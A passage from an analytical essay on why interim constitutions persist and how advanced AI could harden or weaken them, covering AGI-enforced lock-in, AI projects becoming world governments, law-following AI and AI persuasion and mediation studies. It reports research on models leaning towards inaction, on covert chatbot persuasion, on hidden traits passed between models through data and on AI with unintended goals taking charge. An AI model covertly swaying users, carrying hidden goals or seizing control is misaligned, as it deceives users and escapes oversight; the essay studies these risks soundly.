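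But the citizens may have AI too. The holder gains only if AI helps the holder more than it helps the opposition. If AI doubled the citizens' strength while *φ* rose from 2 to 4, the landowners would spend 20 again and the citizens would again win a quarter of the time.

### When the others' consent stops mattering

In the base example, replacing the interim order requires the consent of A, B and C. Suppose B and C have vetoes because B's region supplies the soldiers and C's region pays most of the taxes. If AI can provide the security and the revenue, A no longer needs either of them.

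A could now end the interim order alone, but it could also write the new settlement alone. The settlement in the example is worth 130 in total. Before, B and C would each have refused a share below 34, but now A could give them 10 each and keep 110.

Alternatively, A could keep the interim order and take more from it. Suppose A takes 10 of the 30 that each of the others gets from continuing. If somebody then proposed the original settlement, the figures would be:

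| Party | New settlement (*N*) | Continuing (*K*) | Reopening cost (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (holder) | 46 | 60 | 4 | −18 |
| B | 42 | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 42 | 20 | 4 | 18 |

The three parties would still gain 18 between them from the settlement, as in the base example. To buy A's consent, B and C would have to pay more than 18 in total. If they paid 10 each, each would end up with 28 after the cost of the talks, which is less than the 30 each had under the interim order before A stopped needing them. They would still be wise to accept. A would also have to trust them to pay. Even if they promised A their entire combined gain of 36, A would refuse unless it thought payment more than 50 per cent likely. When A's income from office had risen by only 5, that threshold was about 19 per cent.

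### A constitution that AGI enforces

A ruler with obedient machines might still die, make a mistake or lose a war. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could make institutions last despite all this, for millions of years or more. William MacAskill gives a shorter version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in which a country or alliance that dominates the world wants to make a constitution permanent:

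1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts that AGI in charge, or designs all police and military AI to obey the constitution and to accept the AGI's rulings in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it restarts the original AGI to check that they still have the same goal.

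Constitutions often change because each generation of judges reads the text differently, and step 4 addresses this. MacAskill compares the step to bringing back the American founders' ghosts to ask what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues add that many copies of an AI system with slightly different experiences could vote, which would cancel out random changes in any one copy. A very cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from any argument that might change their values, though this might end progress in philosophy.

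The argument requires AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and reliable methods for giving it the intended goal, which nobody has yet. If developers never find these methods but keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues think AI with unintended goals could end up in charge. The institution must also be strong enough to defeat any attack. They claim that all this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would choose it.

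An AGI could enforce the clause that ends an interim constitution as faithfully as its other clauses. But any flaw in the text, such as a missing deadline or a badly worded procedure, would last as long as the AGI kept enforcing it. In 1990 German politicians could choose between two routes to reunification and argue about what each required. An AGI with a fixed reading of the text might not allow that argument.

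MacAskill also considers holders who do not die, either because medicine stops ageing or because they leave behind digital copies of themselves. With such copies, Stalin could have filled the army and the police with versions of himself. There might then never be a change of holder, which is the most useful test for telling the mechanisms apart. Holders would also have more reason to stay, since they could enjoy power for centuries. And if they could design the minds of new citizens, human or digital, they might not need surveillance, because the citizens would already support them.

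Outside shocks could become rarer too. Defeat in the Crimean War forced Russia's rulers to accept railways, but a government that dominated the world would have no rival to lose to. Better forecasting would help it avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters. New inventions would upset its plans less often once researchers had made most possible discoveries.

Holders wouldn't need all these advantages at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It fits the definition of hardening because the regime becomes less likely to end in any given year. If it has a 10 per cent chance of falling during each term, the yearly chance is about 1 per cent in the first term, 0.5 per cent in the second and 0.25 per cent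 in the third.

A regime like this could last a very long time without being permanent. It would have a 73 per cent chance of surviving three terms, or 70 years, and a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven terms, or 1,270 years. If the risk stayed the same in every term, the regime would eventually fail. To have a real chance of lasting forever, it would also need each term to be safer than the one before. If the chance of failure halved each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never ending. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen, and notes that even a world dictator might later choose to give up power.

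### How an AGI project could become a world government

The Forethought note on AGI and world government, by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains how one group could gain that much power without setting out to govern. The obvious body to command the first AGI is the board of the project that builds it. If the AGI then quickly helped to build much more capable AI, the project could automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make its board a world government.

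For this to happen, progress must be very fast, last long enough to create an enormous lead, and depend little on outside suppliers. Nobody knows whether these conditions will hold. MacAskill and Hadshar describe their note as work in progress and accept that progress may stall or that competitors may soon catch up.

Holders of advanced AI can escape control only if other people also fail to intervene in time. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to escape, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. A national project could face threats of war from other countries, or lose access to parts needed to make chips. A group of allied governments would be harder to stop from outside, especially if its members controlled the whole chip supply chain. Yet MacAskill and Hadshar prefer such a group because its members could restrain one another. If they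 are right, whether an interim AGI project kept its promise to renegotiate would depend mainly on its own members.

The speed of progress also affects when the parties should negotiate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that total AI thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, a review due after five years would follow about fifty years' worth of change. They conclude that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins, while the parties still need one another.

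### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Rulers who need their citizens less answer to them less | Historical evidence from rentier states |
| Police AI reduces protest and the hiring of police | Measured in one country, with moderate effects |
| AI can replace most soldiers and officials | Conjecture, extending current trends |
| An AGI can keep the same goal for centuries | Conjecture: computers can store a text without errors, but nobody has shown that a system that keeps learning will keep its goals |
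| Short periods of secure rule lead to longer ones | Many rulers have extended their power, but none indefinitely |
| The first AGI project can dominate the world | Conjecture about the speed, size and concentration of progress |

An interim government could become harder to remove even if only the first two steps held, but the claim that nobody could ever remove it needs much more support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated power does not by itself mean permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available corrections would fail.

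### Rivals, suppliers and governments

Competition among AI developers is the most immediate limit on the holders' advantage. Several companies are developing advanced AI, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. An opposition party could therefore use AI almost as capable as the holders' to organise supporters or expose fraud.

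But besides a model, the holder has the cameras, the government's data and the weapons, and can buy more computing power. Developers may keep their strongest models to themselves, so the real gap may be larger than the one between public models. A gap of a few months would also matter much more if progress became very fast.

Wide access to AI does not guarantee a definitive settlement either. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could make a state despotic, or could help private groups grow so strong that the state loses its authority. In the second case the holder would lose power, but there might be no government left to put a new constitution into effect.

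Governments can also overrule AI developers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the American law and national security publication Lawfare, discusses the episode. The episode is good evidence that a private company could not easily become a world government today. This government power offers no protection when the holder is the government, because the person who is supposed to leave would control it.

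Most holders would also depend on new people. An interim president in a poor country would need foreign companies to supply chips, models and repairs, and those companies or their governments could refuse. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI agents cannot feel loyalty to a regime or fear prison, so a ruler who relies on them takes on a new kind of risk. A ruler with machine soldiers might fear a hidden instruction or a software fault more than a mutiny.

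### AI that follows the law

Another possible correction is to design AI to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government, especially when the orders would break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The proposal has a precedent in the law on human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else break it.

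A Lawfare article uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they served. It discusses a hypothetical from the US Supreme Court in which a president orders commandos to kill a political rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent.

Some developers already train models for this kind of refusal. Anthropic describes the values it intends its models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that the document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Another Lawfare article argues that such a document differs from a political constitution,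 which limits a ruler's power to protect the people. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it. A government could also choose or train a model without these rules.

Provisional orders pose a further difficulty because their holders often change the law before they act. An AI system that followed the latest text would have helped Kiir hold elections without a permanent constitution. To refuse, it would have had to judge whether his amendment was lawful. In Somalia, it would have had to decide which of two constitutions was in force. Such questions would be hard even for a well-designed AI system, and a system that settled them alone would have great power over the exit.

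LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also raises the risk of "perfect enforcement". Officials sometimes soften a bad law by not applying it fully, but machines might apply every interim decree exactly as written. Law-following AI would therefore do the most good where the law sets a clear date for the holders to leave and a court they don't control can interpret it.

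### AI as a way to make promises credible

Some holders would leave power if they could trust the others to keep a bargain, and AI might help by enforcing it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and design all their police and military AI to enforce it. The same method could work within a country. The AI systems that control the treasury could pay a former leader's pension every year, whoever was in office, and those that control the army could accept a new commander's orders from the agreed date.

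This could solve the problem that blocked the earlier bargain, in which A needed a little over 3 to leave. If A saw a 95 per cent chance of being paid, a promise of about 3.2 would be enough. AI could protect an amnesty in the same way, by refusing to help with any prosecution that broke the agreement. The laboratory study of the political Coase theorem found that only large improvements in commitment made much difference, and a machine that could not break a promise would be a very large improvement.

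Each side would need proof that every relevant system followed the agreement and had no hidden instructions. MacAskill thinks such proof is possible in principle, if researchers become much better at reading a trained system's goals from its internal structure. Without it, AI could make promises less credible than they are now, because human officials are at least a familiar risk, and some of them would object to cheating or tell the press. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that states and companies act only through their agents, so nobody will want a deal with a party that can't show its agents will carry it out. Its example is two AGI developers considering an agreement to split their profits.

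Making promises enforceable does not guarantee fair terms. Once A no longer needs B and C, an enforceable promise would let them buy their way out, but at the high price in the table. They would do better to bind A while it still depends on their soldiers and taxes.

### Would rivals keep any order from lasting?

Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that past rulers could not preserve their societies unchanged because they died, new generations held different values, and no government could watch everything. Natural disasters also upset their plans, and many governments wanted improvement more than permanence. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change but may not end competition between societies. Another government can still attack one that has complete control at home.

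This objection appeared on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. Karnofsky summarizes the blog's view of the future as one in which populations grow until people must work almost all the time to survive. Competition could produce this result even though no ruler would choose it. A government that spent its resources on preserving an old constitution might lose to one that spent them on growth.

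Karnofsky replies that competition could end in several ways. The first country with very advanced AI could make the equivalent of centuries of progress in a few months and defeat the others. The major powers could divide up territory, perhaps with a treaty they could enforce. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody tried conquest. He says he is far from confident about this and that it is one of the less developed parts of his argument.

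If Hanson is right, an interim order would have trouble lasting forever, but its fall might not bring the promised settlement. A stronger rival would replace it with whatever order it preferred. The holder might also use the outside threat to justify another extension.

Karnofsky's best reply is that a society has to keep avoiding permanent rule, because once it adopts such rule it may never get to reconsider. If there is a 2 per cent chance each decade that some government makes its rule permanent, the chance of avoiding this for 500 years is only about 36 per cent. Page's theorem about history ceasing to matter would not help, because it does not cover a condition that a society cannot leave. Hanson therefore has to argue that no government can make its rule permanent while rivals exist.

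## How advanced AI changes the other three mechanisms

Most interim governments will need soldiers, clerks and coalition partners for some time, so whether these governments end will not depend only on the holder's power. Officials may find the interim rules too useful to give up, voters may prefer what they know, and negotiators may dread starting again. AI can strengthen or weaken each of these mechanisms.

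### Offices that can no longer work without the system

Suppose an interim ministry starts using an AI system to assess applications for mining licences. It stops hiring geologists, the older ones retire, and after ten years nobody there can judge an application unaided. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar loss of expertise across a whole government. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, until the institution can neither do that work nor challenge what its AI systems recommend. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. Sahoo chose the simulation's equations and settings without using data from real institutions, so these figures are not a forecast.

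Medicine offers some field evidence that skills fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before the clinics adopted AI. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

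Handing work to AI does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In a provisional order, it also matters whether relying on AI means relying on the interim rules. The ministry in the example depends on its licensing system, not on the interim constitution. If the permanent ministry can take over the system, its data and the right to change its instructions, this dependence gives nobody a reason to keep the interim rules. It does give people a reason to keep them if the holder's party owns the system, or if the contract ends with the interim government.

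### Arthur's equation, adapted to delegation

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of adoption to the choice of handing work to AI. In Arthur's version, the payoff was a fixed value plus a gain for each earlier adopter. Hila replaces the fixed value with the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes:

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

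Here *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the work, *C* is the effort, and *r* is what each adopter adds for the others. Quality may improve at first, but it falls once so many people delegate that errors spread and fewer people can catch them. From then on, another adopter raises the payoff only if *r* exceeds the resulting loss of quality divided by *C*.

In a hypothetical government with 100 offices, delegated work starts with a quality of 10 and an effort of 2, *r* is 0.03, and quality starts to fall after the twentieth office delegates.

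| Offices that delegate | Payoff if each further office lowers quality by 0.05 | Payoff if each lowers it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

In the middle column, quality drops from 10 to 6, yet delegating becomes more attractive as more offices do it. Hila calls this delegation lock-in, because careful users join in to avoid being left behind. In the last column, adoption limits itself. If doing the work by hand is worth 4.5, offices stop adopting at about 75. But if those 75 have lost their trained staff and working by hand is worth only 3.5 to them, they would keep delegating even if the payoff from delegating fell to 4. Lost skills can therefore keep people in an arrangement after the increasing returns have run out.

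Hila has no data. The equation divides quality by effort, so making AI easier to use also magnifies the harm from each loss of quality, and the systems that are easiest to use would reach their limit soonest. This result depends on the form of the equation and may be an accident of it. Hila also expects audits, disclosure rules and open discussion to keep some users checking their results, in which case lock-in would be incomplete.

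### Successor models and the fixed costs of stability

AI models can also pass on provisional choices to later models. Anthropic has said that it uses Claude to write training examples and rank answers for future versions of Claude. Each generation could therefore make it easier to produce a similar one. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that this inheritance can be hard to detect. They gave one model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a developer can avoid this kind of inheritance by using a different starting point, but inspecting the training data might not reveal it.

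Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes a larger set-up cost. AGI could speed up new inventions, wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would need a far more stable government just to keep their positions, or survive, for a normal lifetime. They might have to pay for central enforcement of international agreements and constant checks on essential AI systems. After that, making the government last ten or a hundred times longer might cost little more.

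Suppose it takes 100 units of resources to secure an order for 10 years, and another 5 for each tenfold increase in duration. Securing it for a thousand years would then take 110. Leaders who would never have committed 110 units to a thousand-year order might well add the last 10 after spending the first 100. Forethought acknowledges that other factors could increase the resources needed for additional stability, and nobody has built such a system, so this is conjecture.

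Forethought adds that leaders would not need to decide at the start what to preserve. They could make society stable first and settle its values over hundreds of years. This closely resembles the proposals for a minimal interim regime that keeps the world safe while people deliberate. The systems that protect such a long deliberation could also keep the regime in place if the deliberation never ended.

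### AI and the cost of switching

AI also makes some old commitments much cheaper to undo. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a programming language called Zig, and errors in handling memory kept causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that moving its 535,496 lines to another language, Rust, would have taken a small team a year, with other improvements frozen. He writes that, until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. In May 2026 he made the move in 11 days, with Claude doing the writing:

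1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should become patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. They tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the files, and two others reviewed each change. The reviewers saw only the new code and had instructions to look for faults.
4. Claude fixed the errors until the program passed Bun's existing tests.

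The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and that none of it would compile. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices, and reports that hardly any users noticed the change. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had a reason to make the project look good, but the new version has been in daily use since June.

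A new constitution would require similar changes to thousands of licences, contracts, forms and local laws that name interim bodies. AI could draft those changes and show judges which old rulings still apply. In the example of ten years' use, this help could be enough to win back the holder's consent.

Bun had a test suite with about a million checks of what the program should do. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. No country has a comparable list of what its laws should do in each case. Sumner was also trying to keep the program's behaviour the same, whereas a definitive settlement is supposed to change how a country works. And he could simply decide to switch. Almost nobody else had to agree, so AI did nothing to reduce the number of people whose agreement was needed.

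### Developers' rules for their own models

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how each company wants its models to behave, are a present-day test of increasing returns. Both companies treat their document as unfinished. Anthropic wrote in the January 2026 constitution that parts of it would probably look misguided later, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since publishing a first draft in May 2024.

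Both companies have changed these documents substantially. Anthropic's 2023 version was a list of short principles, many adapted from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the 2026 version, a long essay, the company explains its reasons and sets out what Claude should put first when its aims conflict. OpenAI reorganised its document in February 2025 around a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by who gave them, and later added principles for teenage users.

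Each company decides alone what to change, though both have consulted the public. About 1,000 Americans helped draft an experimental constitution for Anthropic in 2023, and OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world in 2025. Anthropic also asks its models for comments.

No outsider can block a revision, so little except people's reliance on the old rules could keep these documents from changing. Customers had built products around the models' behavior, and staff had built training methods around the texts, yet both companies made large changes within three years. Reliance has evidently not prevented change so far, but this is a mild test, because three years is a short time and a company gives up no power by rewriting its own document.

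The documents are weaker as promises to end a provisional arrangement. Anthropic gives human oversight of AI a very high priority during what it calls the current period of AI development, and expects to give its models more freedom as trust grows. It has set no date or measurable condition for ending that period, so a reader in 2036 could not use the text to show that Anthropic was late.

On balance, AI probably weakens the increasing returns that come from paperwork, training and settled case law, and strengthens those that come from systems the successor can't take over. Knowing who owns an interim government's AI systems is therefore more useful when assessing it than knowing how much it uses them.

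### Advisers that lean towards inaction

People can become attached to an AI model, as they can to a constitution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, so users' attachment delayed the replacement by about six months.

A less visible problem is that AI advisers may themselves be biased toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so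 more strongly than people did. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, separate a model's bias towards inaction from its view about the right outcome by asking each question in two versions. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering badly. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that favours putting the deer down will answer "yes" to asking and "no" to objecting. A model that answers "no"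 both times has chosen inaction, even though the deer is put down only in the second version.

Across 218 such pairs, the rate of double inaction ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent as model size increased. Most of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and Lee and colleagues raised the rates by selecting dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. But in five further models that they describe as frontier models, those dilemmas also brought out more of the bias than a random selection did. A low rate of double inaction does not always mean little bias, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose action both times in 23 per cent of pairs, more than any other model in the main test.

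The bias also depends on how people question the model. Lee and colleagues found that it fell when they had a model state a general principle before answering, and rose when a model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, perhaps because the first answer was already cautious. A minister who asks an AI adviser to "play devil's advocate" might therefore get more cautious advice.

None of these tests included questions about constitutions, and a bias towards inaction isn't quite the same as status quo bias. *CogBias* (2026), a project on measuring bias in language models, defines the bias towards inaction separately, as a tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Most interim orders continue unless somebody replaces them, so both biases would favour keeping them. But if an order will lapse unless somebody renews it, an adviser biased towards inaction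 would lean towards letting it end, even though that would change the status quo.

### When models learn from the people they advise

A shared AI adviser could also make a whole society more certain of its existing beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models one AI adviser and many users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user combines private observations with the adviser's estimate, which is itself based on what all the users believe. Because the users treat that estimate as independent evidence, they count their own earlier opinions twice, become too confident, and pass that confidence back to the adviser.

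Let *N* be the number of participants including the adviser, *λ*<sub>1</sub> the weight the adviser gives each user's belief, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> the weight each user gives the adviser's. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(*N* − 1) × *λ*<sub>1</sub> × *λ*<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 users, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With 10,000 users, weights of 0.01 would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues expect people to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth because new observations outweigh the echoed opinions.

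They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" whose only information was the agents' own opinions. On all four topics, the agents eventually clustered near one extreme.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of users' moral, political and religious ideas in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, as the theory predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and cannot say what caused the drops.

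An interim constitution could become permanent in this way if people asked an AI model what "the constitution" required and repeated the answer without the word "interim", and developers then trained the next model on what those people wrote. No study has tested this. The theoretical model also describes beliefs about a fact, whereas people can know that a constitution is provisional and still grow used to it.

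### Persuasion in the open and in secret

Even if AI advisers lean towards the existing order, AI campaigners might still persuade people to stop supporting it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten British policy questions, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. A conversation with a debater moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while one with AI moved it by about 13. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations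 for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

These participants had agreed to have a conversation, which most voters never do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test a more ordinary situation. They randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot,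 and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more precise scale, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero, but only a tenth as large as that of the open conversation. The chatbot brought up the argument in only 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of users in that group never saw it. Even for those who did, the estimated effect was much smaller than that of the open conversation. The covert mentions were short, and users whose habits exposed them to more than twice as many were no more persuaded.

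A holder who secretly ordered a popular chatbot to defend the interim constitution should therefore expect little effect. Users might also notice the bias. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, though they trusted it about as much. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and deliberately kept them mild. A government could retrain a model or keep up the effort for years, and a referendum campaign would create many more opportunities to influence users. Even an effect of 1 point would matter in a very close vote.

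Both sides can use open persuasion, so it doesn't inherently favor the existing order. It helps whichever campaign has the better AI system and can get voters to talk to that system. The holder often has more money, but a reform party with a good model could now give long, well-informed answers to voters it could never have afforded to canvass.

AI could also reduce honest caution by telling each voter how a new settlement would affect them, but whether that helps depends on who gets the information. The hypothetical reform with 51 winners failed because some voters knew their own outcome and others did not. If only some people can afford an AI adviser, a good settlement might therefore be less likely to pass than if nobody had one.

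Together, these studies suggest that AI may slightly strengthen status quo bias in private advice, and that it can shift opinion much further, in either direction, in an open campaign.

### AI mediators and cheap bargaining

AI could make a new settlement easier to negotiate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published tests of an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. It worked in four steps:

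1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. The system drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them.
3. It used a voting rule to pick the statement with the broadest predicted support.
4. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also took account of the minority's objections. However, the human mediators were participants assigned to the role, and nobody in the groups stood to lose an office or a source of income.

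Others have since used AI with much larger groups. In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted over the next 25 years, and about 8,000 people took part online. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised thousands of proposals, and the city found very wide agreement on more than half of them. AI could give constitutional drafters a similar list of points that need no further argument. Drafters would still spend most of their time on the remaining points, because it is harder to agree on who controls the army than on what a city needs.

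Many bargains that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much work to find the people affected, learn what they want and write an agreement. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made the broader argument in 2025 that personal AI agents could do this work for millions of people at once, within basic rights and laws that the state would continue to enforce. In the exit condition, such agents would lower *c* and might also find better versions of *N*.

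But agents that bargain quickly do not solve the commitment problem, and secrecy is another obstacle. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Each side gains by pretending to want the deal less than it does. More capable agents cannot avoid this problem by arguing better. They might avoid it if each side could inspect the other's agent and confirm that it was telling the truth, but a party with something to hide would have reason to refuse.

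### What could make talks more expensive

Cheap drafting removes only part of the reopening cost. In the base example, the cost to each party was 4. Suppose AI cuts the cost of negotiating time and drafting by 80 per cent, but a bad deal becomes three times as damaging because control of powerful AI is now at stake:

| Part of the cost | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating time | 1 | 0.2 |
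| Drafting and ratification | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Settled clauses contested again | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of a worse deal | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertain authority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total (*c*) | 4 | 4.8 |

The total cost rises even though the paperwork has become almost free. A would still agree, since it gains 6 from the settlement before costs, but it would refuse if the risk of a worse deal rose above 4.2. If AI also doubled A's gain to 12, A would be keener than before, so higher stakes do not always deter agreement. They are more likely to deter a party that fears an irreversible loss, as it might if its rivals gained control of the strongest systems.

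Unequal access to good AI advisers would add to that fear. In the persuasion experiments, the same kind of AI beat expert debaters at full speed and length but only tied with them when researchers limited both. Those were conversations with members of the public, and bargaining between governments may work differently. Still, a small party with a weak system has some reason to expect a bad deal from opponents with a strong one, and the simplest way to avoid that is not to negotiate. Giving every party the same adviser would help if they all trusted its supplier.

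The pace of change may be the hardest problem. Nepal's talks took about eight years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, similar talks would have to finish in less than ten months to face no more change than Nepal's did. AI could produce drafts that quickly, but parties would still need time to consult their members, hold a vote and see whether their opponents kept early promises. If they let AI agents renegotiate the terms continuously, people might approve settlements they had no time to understand.

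AI is therefore likely to make it easier to negotiate narrow agreements, such as how to share a river or transfer an agency's staff. But it could easily make it harder to negotiate a settlement that decides who controls AI itself, which an interim AGI project would eventually have to do.

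## Designing an interim arrangement that ends

Parties can most easily arrange an exit before the interim order begins, when nobody holds its offices yet and each side still needs the others. They have to decide when the order ends, who drafts its successor, what happens if they don't agree on one, who can extend the order, what officeholders receive for leaving, and who enforces the end.

### How much to make provisional

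Some parties do not need an interim constitution. Ginsburg and Alston examine it alongside another device for moving between regimes, the transitional provision, a clause that applies only during the changeover and is often part of a permanent constitution. If the parties disagree about only a few subjects, temporary clauses on those subjects leave much less to reopen later than an interim constitution would. An interim constitution is worthwhile when the parties cannot agree on the basic structure of the state and are likely to gain missing information or trust with time.

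Time may also favour one side. *What's in a Name*, a law review article on transitional constitutions, points out that a minority may prefer to wait if it expects migration, birth rates or a foreign power to increase its influence. That expectation gives the minority good reason both to accept an interim order and to prolong it.

### The end date

Legislatures have long passed temporary laws. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) gives English examples from as early as 1571, and by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had committees that reported which ones needed renewing. Jefferson argued in a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that every law and constitution should expire.

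Jefferson reasoned that the earth belongs to the living, so a decision loses its authority once most of the adults who could have made it are dead. From a French table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that half the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He thought a law with a time limit was "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal", because a majority seeking repeal must overcome unequal representation, factions and bribery. An end date shifts the burden of assembling a majority to the people who want to keep the law.

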